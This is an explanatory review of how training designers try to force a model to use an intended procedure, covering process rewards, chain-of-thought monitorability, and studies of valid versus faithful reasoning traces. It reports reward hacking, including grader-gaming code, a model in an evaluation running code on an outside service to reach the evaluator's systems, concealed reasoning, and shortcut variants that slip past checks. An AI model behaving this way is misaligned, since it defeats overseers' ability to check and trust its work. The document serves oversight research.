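# Forcing a particular solution procedure in training tasks, and what it does to oversight

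## What it means to force a procedure, and why overseers want it

Forcing a solution procedure means building a training task so that an AI model can succeed at it only by a method the designer has chosen. Developers usually specify only what a good result looks like and accept whatever method the model learns in training. The models are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Developers now also run them as agents that write code, browse the web and carry out tasks over many steps.

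The *intended procedure* is the method the designer wants the model to use, as distinct from the result the designer wants. An *unintended route* is any other way of getting the reward or the right answer. Some unintended routes are harmless, like factorising a quadratic by eye when the teacher expected the formula. Others are cheats, like reading the answer out of a file left on the test machine.

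Designers care which method a model uses partly because it affects performance. A model that has learned a general method should handle problems that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training examples in some controlled way (longer, for instance), where remembered answers are no use. Designers also care because the method affects oversight. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines *monitorability* as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability seems to be falling. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests of models, reports that several of the properties that support it are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model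 lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. Having a model work by a method people already know may be one way to recover some monitorability.

### Training, reward and the chain of thought

Developers train models by example and by reward. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they supply finished texts, such as worked solutions, and adjust the model to make similar texts more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, and a program, a person or another model gives each one a score, called the *reward*. Developers then adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models that reason at length commonly get both kinds of training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual sequence as fine-tuning on long written solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on problems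 whose answers a program can check.

The *chain of thought* is the text a model writes while working, before its final answer. A *trace* is a written record of a procedure's steps. It may serve as training data or come from the model itself.

An *outcome-based reward* depends only on the final result, while a *process-based reward* depends on the steps taken, whether or not the result also counts. The textbook chapter *Process Oversight* uses chess to explain why scoring steps is useful. A player may make many good moves and still lose, so feedback on each move helps the player learn which moves were good in a way the result alone can't. But scoring steps can take more expertise than scoring results. Anyone with the right instruments can score a new processor design by its power consumption and area, but scoring the design process takes someone who knows how to lay out a chip.

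An outcome-based reward is the same for every route to the right answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists shortcuts that models can learn under such a reward, including memorised patterns, spurious correlations and surface cues unrelated to correct reasoning. *Reward hacking* is a more specific term for getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing what the designer meant. For example, if a grader runs the same five tests on every piece of code, code that detects those tests and prints the expected outputs gets full marks.

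### Ways of forcing a method

Suppose a designer wants a model to solve mazes by systematic search, backing up from each dead end to try the next opening. The direct way is to show the model the steps. *Process Oversight* uses this kind of task to describe procedural cloning. Ordinary imitation learning pairs each position with the expert's move. Procedural cloning adds the intermediate steps of the expert's search to the training data, and the model then writes out similar steps before it moves.

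The designer can also reward each step that a person, a program or a scoring model judges correct, which researchers have tried mostly in mathematics. Or the designer can state the method in the instructions, for example by telling the model to search the maze breadth-first and list every square it visits. An instruction takes almost no effort to write, but by itself it doesn't change the rewards, so a model that solves the maze another way gets the same score unless something checks which method it used.

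Showing, rewarding and instructing make the intended procedure more likely. Other designs try to make the alternatives fail. A *disguised task* keeps the same logic but uses new names, symbols or wording (the literature calls this surface-form obfuscation). *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text the model has seen before, which typically works only when the surface of the problem changes little. A model should therefore fail the disguised version if it only remembers the answer, but not if it works the answer out.

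Closing off routes is a blunter method, in which the designer deletes the answer file, withdraws the calculator or repairs the faulty test. This doesn't block routes that nobody has listed, and a model under test may go to great lengths to find one. AISI once misconfigured an evaluation of hacking skills so that no one could solve it by the intended procedure, which left only unintended ones. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

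A designer can also make the task too hard to solve without written reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each small piece of text in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to upper ones. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can hold, the model has to write out intermediate results, because the text written so far is the only way to carry them from the upper layers back to the lower ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The paper distinguishes this necessity from a mere propensity to think out loud, which later training could remove.

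How hard a task must be to force a model to write out its working keeps changing. In AISI's tests, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, without any written working. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. A task that forced those models to write out their working may not force the newer one to.

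### What designers hope for, and what could go wrong

An overseer who knows the method knows what each step should look like, so they can check the steps one at a time and may notice a departure before the result goes wrong. *Process Oversight* argues that rewarding a sequence of steps people endorse should, in theory, remove much of the problem of reward hacking, because good results no longer have to serve as a proxy for good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues mostly want developers to leave the chain of thought readable, but they also accept that supervising it could make models reason more safely and allow supervision of tasks whose results are hard to judge. If such supervision dramatically improved a model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct fits what its developers intend, they think a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability.

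Outcome-based training doesn't reward or penalise the chain of thought directly; the reasoning only has to help the model reach a rewarded answer. It can therefore contain things that training penalises in the final output, such as a plan to cheat, and a monitor can read them there. Once the reward depends on how the steps look, steps that look right earn reward whether or not the model used them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when a scoring model rewards plausible-looking steps instead of valid ones, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly points out that the scorers are themselves models trained on imperfect data, so a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their quirks without reasoning any better.

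The extreme case is *concealed reasoning*, in which the model's written reasoning no longer shows the strategy it is using. One suspected cause is penalizing reasoning that looks bad. Researchers call both this and disguising a task "obfuscation", which is confusing because the designer disguises the task, and the model may still reason about it openly.

The hope and the worry may each be right about different tasks, probably depending largely on how easily a model can write a convincing trace without following the procedure. If a program checks every step of the search against the actual maze, a fake trace must contain a correct search to pass, so faking saves little work. But when a person or another model judges the trace by its plausibility, writing a fluent account can take far less work than following the procedure it describes.

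### Right answers, valid traces and faithful traces

"Using the right method" is ambiguous, and an overseer can get one version without the others. A right answer is just a correct final result. A *valid trace* is one whose steps follow the rules of the procedure and lead to the stated answer. A *faithful trace* reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a faithful trace can still be wrong, because it may accurately record bad reasoning. A trace can also be valid without being faithful.

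A right answer is poor evidence that the trace is valid. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that grades each reasoning step against a supplied text, found that 49.5% of the traces with at least one faulty step still reached the correct answer. (It calls such steps "unfaithful", meaning unfaithful to the supplied text, which is closer to "invalid" as defined above.) Sometimes the model used a remembered fact instead of the supplied text, and the fact happened to match the answer key. Sometimes it made errors, partly detected them, and later corrected its conclusion but left the errors in the trace.

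An overseer can check a trace's validity by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker, or replaying the commands an agent issued. Checking its faithfulness takes an experiment. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does not, the trace is little evidence of how the model computed the answer. Another test, described in *Process Oversight*, is to cut the chain of thought short and see whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the steps may have been a justification for a conclusion already reached. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that reason in writing before they act in the physical world, sets a stricter standard. It counts a trace as mechanistically faithful only if the decision causally depends on its steps. Verifying this requires controlled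 interventions on the trace, and the paper considers mechanistic faithfulness generally impractical to train for directly.

A model's explanation can be valid without being faithful, even for simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 by tracing how its internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, influence one another. The researchers found pathways running in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Every step in that account is correct and the steps lead to 95, so the trace is valid, but it isn't faithful because the model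 used a different method to add the numbers.

Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn mental arithmetic without such guidance and developed its own method. So a valid but unfaithful trace can arise even when training puts no pressure on the method. A designer rewarding this model for describing the carrying method could have given it full reward without changing how it added, because its description was already perfect.

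The finding has limits. Claude gave its account after a one-word answer. If it had written the columns out first, it might have used that text to compute the answer. The researchers also say that their method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the results takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words. Claude's written reasoning was also faithful on some problems and unfaithful on others. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step Claude had written down, the square root of 64. On one that needed the cosine of a large number, where they had supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

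How much the trace's faithfulness matters depends on what the overseer is trying to do. An engineer who needs a correct load calculation can accept any valid trace, however it was produced, but someone watching for sabotage needs the trace to be at least partly faithful. Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can add a layer of safety even if it doesn't represent the whole reasoning process.

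### An invented example of the payoffs

In a hypothetical example, a model can attempt a task by the intended procedure, which succeeds 40% of the time, or by a shortcut, which succeeds 95% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure or for a shortcut that the designer's check catches. If the check catches a share *d* of shortcuts, the average reward for the shortcut is 0.95 × (1 − *d*).

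| Design (invented figures) | Intended procedure earns | Shortcut earns |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Check catches half of shortcuts | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| Check catches 80% of shortcuts | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same check, but a variant it always misses | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Designer removes the shortcut | 0.40 | 0 |

Even if a check catches half of all shortcuts, the shortcut still does better than the intended procedure. The two routes break even when *d* is 1 − 0.40/0.95, or about 58%. A designer can lower that threshold by making the model better at the intended procedure. If the model succeeded at it 60% of the time, catching about 37% of shortcuts would be enough.

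When the check catches 80% of shortcuts, the intended procedure earns more on average, but the average can mislead. Suppose the shortcut has five variants, and the check always catches four of them and never the fifth. A model that picks among the five at random earns 0.19 on average. A model that uses only the fifth earns 0.95, more than twice the reward for the intended procedure. Over very many attempts, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so if the model ever tries the fifth variant, training will tend to favour it. The check will then catch fewer shortcuts, which the designer may mistake for success. If the check works by reading the trace, the fifth variant could be the same shortcut with a better-looking trace.

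Removing the shortcut reduces its reward to 0 without any check. This works only for shortcuts the designer knows about, and one that nobody thought of still earns a reward of 0.95.

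## Models trained on the steps of a known algorithm

Training a model on the steps of a procedure is easiest to study when the procedure is a textbook algorithm. Researchers can run the algorithm to generate as many correct traces as they want, and a program can check every step the model produces. They don't have to rely on anyone's judgement of what good reasoning looks like, as they do for most of what language models write.

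### Hints for graph networks

Much of this work uses graph neural networks, which are far smaller than language models and produce no text. Such a network stores a list of numbers for each node of a graph and, at each step, updates every node's numbers using messages from the nodes connected to it. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used test of whether these networks can learn 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. The benchmark is named after the textbook authors' initials. For sorting, each item to be sorted is a node, and the network's output links each item to the one before it in sorted order.

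The benchmark also supplies *hints*, which are the algorithm's intermediate states. Insertion sort, for example, takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Given [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], it produces [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], then [2, 4, 5, 3, 1], then [2, 3, 4, 5, 1], and finally [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The hints record the order of the list at each stage, the item being inserted and the position it goes into. Bubble sort and quicksort reach the same final list through different stages, so the network can learn which algorithm to use only from the hints.

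Hints enter training through the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

loss = output loss + (hint loss at step 1 + hint loss at step 2 + …)

The output loss measures the error in the final answer, and each hint loss measures the error in the network's prediction of the algorithm's next state. The predicted hint becomes part of the input to the following step. During training, Veličković and colleagues replaced it with the true hint half the time, to keep early mistakes from causing errors in later steps.

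"The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark" describes hints, the intermediate steps of an algorithm, as fundamental to progress, partly because a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify the algorithm that produced them. A network that has learned the rule for getting from one state to the next should also be able to keep applying it to larger problems. The networks were trained on problems with 16 nodes and tested on problems with 64. One type of network scored over 90% on nearly every task at the training size, but at 64 nodes the best type averaged only 51%.

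In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) tested three types of network on the benchmark, with and without hints. All three did better on the larger problems without hints, by about 5 to 9 percentage points on average. The type with the biggest difference scored 60.0% without hints and 51.0% with them, and did better without them on 22 of the 30 algorithms. The rest of the study used no hints.

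Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, counted how many of a network's pointers already matched its final answer after each step of sorting a list. A network trained without hints had almost all of them in place after the first few steps, so it was apparently working on the whole list in parallel instead of inserting items one at a time.

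The network trained with hints predicted hints that changed in roughly the sequential order of insertion sort. But when the researchers used the part of the network that normally produces the final output to read an answer from the same intermediate states, the result had little to do with the hints. They suggest that a network may learn to predict the hints as a separate task, unrelated to producing the answer. If so, this is a small version of a problem that worries overseers, because the network outputs the steps of the intended procedure while getting its answer some other way.

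These results concern the simplest way of using hints, and later methods used them better. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report that one of these, Hint-ReLIC, raised the insertion-sort score on longer lists of 64 items from 75.3% to 92.7%. It trains the network to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the current step. Their own method scored 98.7% without any hints. It trains the network to treat two lists alike if their items are in the same relative order.

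### Comparing trained networks with the real algorithm

A network might fail to follow an algorithm because it has no way to represent it. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) ruled this out for two algorithms using *neural compilation*, which means calculating a network's weights directly, without training, so that it executes a given algorithm. This also showed them what the network's internals should look like if it were following the procedure.

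The researchers trained networks in the ordinary way on three algorithms. Breadth-first search explores all of a node's neighbours before moving further out, and Bellman–Ford finds shortest paths. Both can do many steps in parallel. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before backing up, so each step depends on the one before. Networks trained with traces of the algorithm's steps averaged 95% on breadth-first search, 87% on Bellman–Ford and 12% on depth-first search. Networks trained without traces averaged 99%, 90% and 16%. Some training settings differed slightly in the runs with traces, so these small differences don't prove that traces did harm, but the traces clearly weren't necessary.

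Networks that did train on traces predicted only the early steps well. The researchers also compared the trained networks' attention weights, which show what information each node draws on, with those of the compiled versions. The weights were barely similar at the start and became less so. In general, a network's accuracy was only weakly related to how closely it followed the algorithm.

Saldyt and Kambhampati's explanation is that training finds shallow, parallel methods more easily than long chains of dependent steps. To test this, they artificially lengthened the breadth-first search traces by expanding one neighbour at a time, and training on them still reached 93%. Training on simplified depth-first search traces reached only 12%. If they are right, a designer who insists on a sequential procedure may be requiring the kind of method that training is least likely to find.

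### When hints do control the computation

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, tracked the CLRS baseline's output loss and hint loss separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely moved. They then took the network's internal state partway through sorting and fed it to the part that produces the final answer. Of 64 lists with 16 items each, 32 came out sorted at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Real insertion sort never finished sorting the same lists before step 14. The original baselines trained for 10,000 steps, so longer training might have reduced the hint loss further.

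The loss formula helps explain this. It rewards the network for predicting hints and for giving the right answer, but it doesn't require the answer to depend on the hints. The numbers that each node carries from step to step can hold anything that helps produce the answer, including a sorted order that the network computed in another way.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, required their networks to put each node and edge into one of a fixed set of states after every step. The networks could carry nothing else forward except the problem's own quantities, such as distances. A separate channel held these quantities, which could influence only which neighbour a node took its message from. With this design and hints, the networks followed the algorithms exactly. They trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and got perfect scores on test graphs of up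 to 1,600 nodes, including for depth-first search. The design also let the researchers prove that the learned algorithms were correct for any input.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the idea to insertion sort. After training on lists of 16 items, their network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items correctly. But it needed extra supervision on the state of the algorithm's inner loop, and without this it failed even on lists of 16. A designer can therefore force the procedure, at least on small problems, by building much of the algorithm into the network. This is useful for studying how networks learn, but someone who knows the algorithm that well could run it directly. The method also doesn't obviously extend to general-purpose language models, which are meant to handle tasks with no known algorithm.

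### Search traces for mazes

Unlike these networks, language models write out their steps and can use them as input for later ones. A written trace might therefore guide the computation in a way that predicted hints did not. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this by training models to find a path through a maze on a 30×30 grid. The models started from random weights, so everything they learned came from this training. They had the architecture of Qwen2.5's 0.5-billion-parameter model, but a vocabulary of only 944 symbols reduced them to about 380 million parameters.

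The intended procedure was A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* gives each square it discovers a score, f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h estimates the remaining distance by counting the rows and columns between the square and the goal, ignoring walls. A square 6 steps from the start, 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, gets 6 + 5 = 11. The algorithm keeps an *open list* of squares it has discovered but not yet explored. It repeatedly moves the lowest-scoring square from this list to a *closed list* and adds that square's free neighbours to the open list. When the goal moves to the closed list, the algorithm traces the path back to the start. Because h never overestimates the remaining distance, this path is as short as possible.

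Each line of a trace records that the algorithm has opened or closed a square, with its coordinates and the two costs. The model read a description of the maze, wrote a trace and then wrote its plan, a list of moves. A checker replayed the trace, keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejected a trace, even one several thousand symbols long, if a single line was malformed, explored a wall, opened a square that wasn't next to the last one closed, or closed a square that wasn't on the open list. It also rejected a trace if the path it led to differed from the model's plan.

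The researchers trained one model on 500,000 corridor mazes, which have no loops, and another on 500,000 cave-like mazes with walls scattered at random. On new corridor mazes, the first model's plans were correct 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those correct plans came with a valid trace, meaning one that followed the rules of A\*. On new cave mazes, the second model's plans were correct 56.2% of the time, and only 81.1% of those had a valid trace, although every trace in its training data was correct.

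The gap widened on harder problems. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on 50,000 corridor mazes whose correct traces were 1,000 to 3,500 symbols long. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of correct plans had valid traces, compared with 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 symbols. Accuracy also fell, from 67.8% to 16.2%, so the model hadn't learned a procedure that it could keep running for longer.

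Next, the researchers shuffled the traces in the training set, so that each maze kept its own correct plan but had the trace of a search through a different maze. They also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the plan was correct. The table gives each model's results on new mazes of the kind it had trained on.

| Training | Corridors: correct plans | Valid traces among these | Caves: correct plans | Valid traces among these |
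|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only, no traces | 10.0% | – | not reported | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Correct traces, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped traces, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

Swapping the traces did not reduce accuracy on corridors and greatly improved it on caves. A second pair of cave models, started from different random weights, also did better with swapped traces (86.8%) than with correct ones (64.9%). Mixing swapped and correct traces was worse than using either alone. In a smaller corridor experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the traces and recovered as the swapped proportion approached 100%. They infer that consistent traces matter more for accuracy than meaningful ones. It is not known why irrelevant traces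 help, but part of the reason may be that writing more text gives a model more computation before it has to commit to a plan.

Reinforcement learning made both models trained on correct traces more accurate, but it affected their traces very differently. The corridor model's traces stayed valid, while the cave model's trace validity fell by almost half. The share of all cave mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace also fell, from about 46% to 39%, so newly solved mazes with bad traces don't explain the whole decline. Across all the test mazes, the cave model wrote fewer malformed lines after reinforcement learning, but the share of traces whose first error was to close a square that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. The reward didn't depend on this bookkeeping, and the model evidently got better at finding paths without it. The corridor model may have differed because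 nearly all its successful attempts already had valid traces, so rewarding success mostly meant rewarding valid traces too.

An overseer also could not rely on the length of a trace to judge how much search a problem needed. For the corridor model, the rank correlation between the length of its traces and the length of the true A\* traces was 0.98 on corridor mazes, which it had trained on, but 0.02 on cave mazes.

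Results were better with a pretrained model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 corridor mazes with the A\* steps written as English sentences. On three types of corridor maze, it got at least 99% of plans right, and every correct plan had a valid trace. Training on correct traces also worked better than training on swapped ones for all three types, with the largest gap (99.3% to 76.6%) on the hardest. On two types of cave maze, which it hadn't trained on, only 34% and 7% of its correct plans had valid traces. Qwen3-8B may have been trained on maze problems before, since fine-tuning on plans alone took it to 99.7% on the mazes most like its fine-tuning data. But its results suggest that swapped traces outperform correct ones only in the small models, while the loss of trace validity on unfamiliar mazes is more general.

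Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that depending on a model's intermediate text for safety monitoring in critical domains is unwise, and recommend verifying the model's solutions externally. Their experiments show that a correct plan doesn't guarantee a valid trace, and that a model can benefit from writing a trace with no relevant content. They don't show that the models trained on correct traces ignored what they had written. To test that, researchers would have to change a step and see whether the plan changes. There is some indirect evidence in the 7 to 8% of all responses where the trace followed the rules of A\* but the model then gave a different path from the one in its trace. In those cases, at least, the model didn't simply copy its plan from the trace.

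### School arithmetic with a known solution

A model might be able to guess a path through a maze from its overall layout. Guessing seems less likely to work in arithmetic, because each result goes into the next calculation. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran similar experiments on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems that imitate school mathematics. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which others, so it can check a solution step by step.

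One of their examples concerns a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses, which is irrelevant. How many organs does a salt marsh have? All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The correct trace has five steps:

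1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 18 + 3 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The checker tests whether the model defines every name before using it, whether each step uses the right inputs, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic test. Computing step 4 from the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands would fail the input test, even though both are 21 and the answer would still be correct. The checker doesn't test how a step combines its inputs, so it occasionally passes a trace that leads to a wrong answer.

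Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations. The salt marsh problem takes 5. They tested the models on problems that take up to 23 operations, with 4,096 at each level. Some models trained on correct traces and some on traces swapped between problems. For others, the researchers scrambled the first part of each trace into a block of symbols in random order and left the rest readable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

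| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace, answer only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The answer is 0 in about 15% of problems, because multiplying by 0 at any step tends to make all later results 0. Scores near 15% are therefore no better than always answering 0.

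The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems correctly at the lengths it had trained on, even though the solutions it wrote were for other problems. The figure is high largely because most of the test problems were short. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 37% of those with ten and 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than those it had trained on, it did about as well as always answering 0. The model that wrote no trace did slightly better throughout, so irrelevant traces didn't help with arithmetic, although they had helped with mazes.

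Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas harder arithmetic problems need more calculations in sequence. The small models could evidently do a few operations, but not fifteen, without writing down anything useful. This fits the earlier argument that a transformer has to write out intermediate results once a calculation gets long enough.

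### Correct answers with invalid traces

The model trained on correct traces was the most relevant to oversight because its designers had done all they could to show it the intended procedure. Only 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace at 15 operations, but this rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. People grading school mathematics solutions by hand had already found correct answers with faulty steps, but here a program could count them exactly and measure how their share grew with problem length.

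None of the 750 traces failed because of a wrong calculation. Just under half had a flaw visible from the trace alone, usually that the checker couldn't parse it. The other 384 looked fine until compared with the problem, and in 377 of these a step had used the wrong inputs. Most of these input errors were harmless. In 234 cases the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step gave the same result anyway, and in 119 the model later multiplied the error by 0. Some of the gap between correct answers and valid traces therefore comes from iGSM itself, which has only 23 possible values and many zeros, so a mistake is less likely to change the answer than it would be in ordinary arithmetic.

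The trace still contained useful information about the answer. In the study's counts for 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. An overseer who could run the checker would learn a lot from it, but the checker needs a complete record of which quantities each step should use, which nobody has for most real tasks. A monitor that checked only for garbled text, undefined names and bad arithmetic would have missed just over half of the invalid traces behind correct answers.

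Some features of the traces that might look like good reasoning came from the training data. Tian Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, trained their models on traces that contained only the necessary steps. The models' solutions also contained only necessary steps, and Ye and colleagues took this as evidence of planning, since the model seemed to know in advance which quantities it would need. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems included no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

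They also changed the question but not the rest of the problem. Normally the question is about the last quantity in the chain, like the number of organs in the marsh. If it is about the salivary glands, the last two steps are unnecessary, but the model sometimes worked them out anyway. In problems of 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant information, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most solutions still had no unnecessary steps, so the model was selecting steps to some extent, but some of what looked like planning was a habit of working towards the end of the chain.

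### What an invalid trace leaves open

A model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning. The clearest evidence is that a model trained with the first 10% of sentences scrambled never wrote a valid trace, yet was as accurate at every length as the model trained on correct traces. About 21% of the symbols in its training traces were scrambled, because the researchers scrambled whole sentences. With 30% scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations was still 75%, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace.

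In one example, the 30% model was given a problem about supermarkets in different business districts. It began with a jumble of name fragments, symbols and numbers, including 22, 14 and 13. Its first readable sentence then gave the number of one type of supermarket as 13. To get that number, the model had to add two quantities. The first is 22, and the second is 22 + 15, which is 14 after taking the remainder. Their sum is 36, which becomes 13 after taking the remainder again. The model had therefore done the calculation correctly and written down the right intermediate numbers, but in an order that no reader could follow. The checker correctly rejects the whole trace, although the scrambled part apparently helped the model reach the answer.

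Less extreme cases are harder to interpret. If a model working on the salt marsh problem writes "manatees" where it should have written "salivary glands", it may have used the wrong quantity, which happened to have the same value, 21. Or it may have used the right quantity internally and named it wrongly. The trace looks the same either way, and Puduppully and colleagues didn't try to measure faithfulness. They say that their results don't show how accurate a safety monitor would be, and that monitoring can be useful even when traces are imperfect.

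The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues reported that their model gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe and got 39.7%. Training for twice as long raised this only to 41.3%. A better-trained model might keep its traces valid on longer problems. All these models are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to frontier systems.

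Training also put no pressure on the models to produce misleading traces. Nobody monitored the traces or penalised steps that looked bad, and the arithmetic models had no reinforcement learning. They were trained only on correct traces, in a fixed format, for problems that a program could check completely. Their traces still became less reliable as the problems differed more from the training data, so an overseer can't assume that traces that are reliable on familiar tasks will stay reliable on harder ones.

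## Tasks disguised so that recall does not work

Training on correct traces shows a model the intended procedure but doesn't stop it from using another. One alternative is to recall the answer, which can be prevented by disguising the task, changing its surface but not its logic. Researchers have used disguised tasks much more to test finished models than to train them.

### News stories without names

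In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues wanted to train neural networks to answer questions about a news story by reading it. They made about a million questions by blanking out one name or term at a time in the bullet-point summaries that CNN and the Daily Mail publish with their articles. But a network could answer some of these questions without the article. For example, in "Could Saccharin help beat X?", X is almost certainly cancer, because the Daily Mail writes so often about things that beat cancer.

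Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced the names with markers. In one story, ent212 is the presenter Jeremy Clarkson and ent193 is a BBC producer, and the network has to identify the producer who will not press charges against ent212. They also reshuffled the markers each time they gave a network the story, so it could never learn who ent212 was. They concluded that a network could answer only by using the article, and that scores would therefore measure reading comprehension.

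But a network can use an article without understanding much of it. The researchers themselves calculated that always choosing the most frequent marker would correctly answer 30.5% of CNN questions. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built a simple classifier from eight kinds of clue, such as how often a marker appears and whether the words around it match those around the blank. It scored 67.9% on CNN, compared with 63.8% for the best of the original networks. Matching the neighbouring words contributed most.

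Chen and colleagues then checked 100 of the questions by hand. In 13, the words around the blank also appeared around the answer in the article. Another 41 paraphrased a single sentence, and 19 gave partial clues, such as a shared word. Only 2 required a reader to combine several sentences. The researchers considered the other 25 more or less unanswerable, in 8 cases because the software that assigned the markers had confused who was who. The disguise forced networks to use the article, but finding the right sentence was usually enough to answer the question.

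*SynthWorlds*, a more recent test, uses two sets of documents with the same structure, one about the real world and one about an invented world where knowing real facts doesn't help. Researchers can estimate how much a model relies on recall by comparing its scores on the two sets.

### A block puzzle under other names

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a required stack. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, to test whether models plan abstractly or rely on what the words mean. Mystery Blocksworld calls the blocks "objects" and renames everything else too.

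| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Put a block down on the table | Succumb |
| Take a block off another | Feast |
| Place a block on another | Overcome |
| Nothing is on the block | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
| One block is on another | Craves |

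Suppose that block *a* is on block *b*, block *c* is alone on the table, and the goal is to put *b* on *c*. Anyone who pictures the blocks can see that *a* must come off first. The plan is to take *a* off *b*, put *a* on the table, pick up *b* and place it on *c*.

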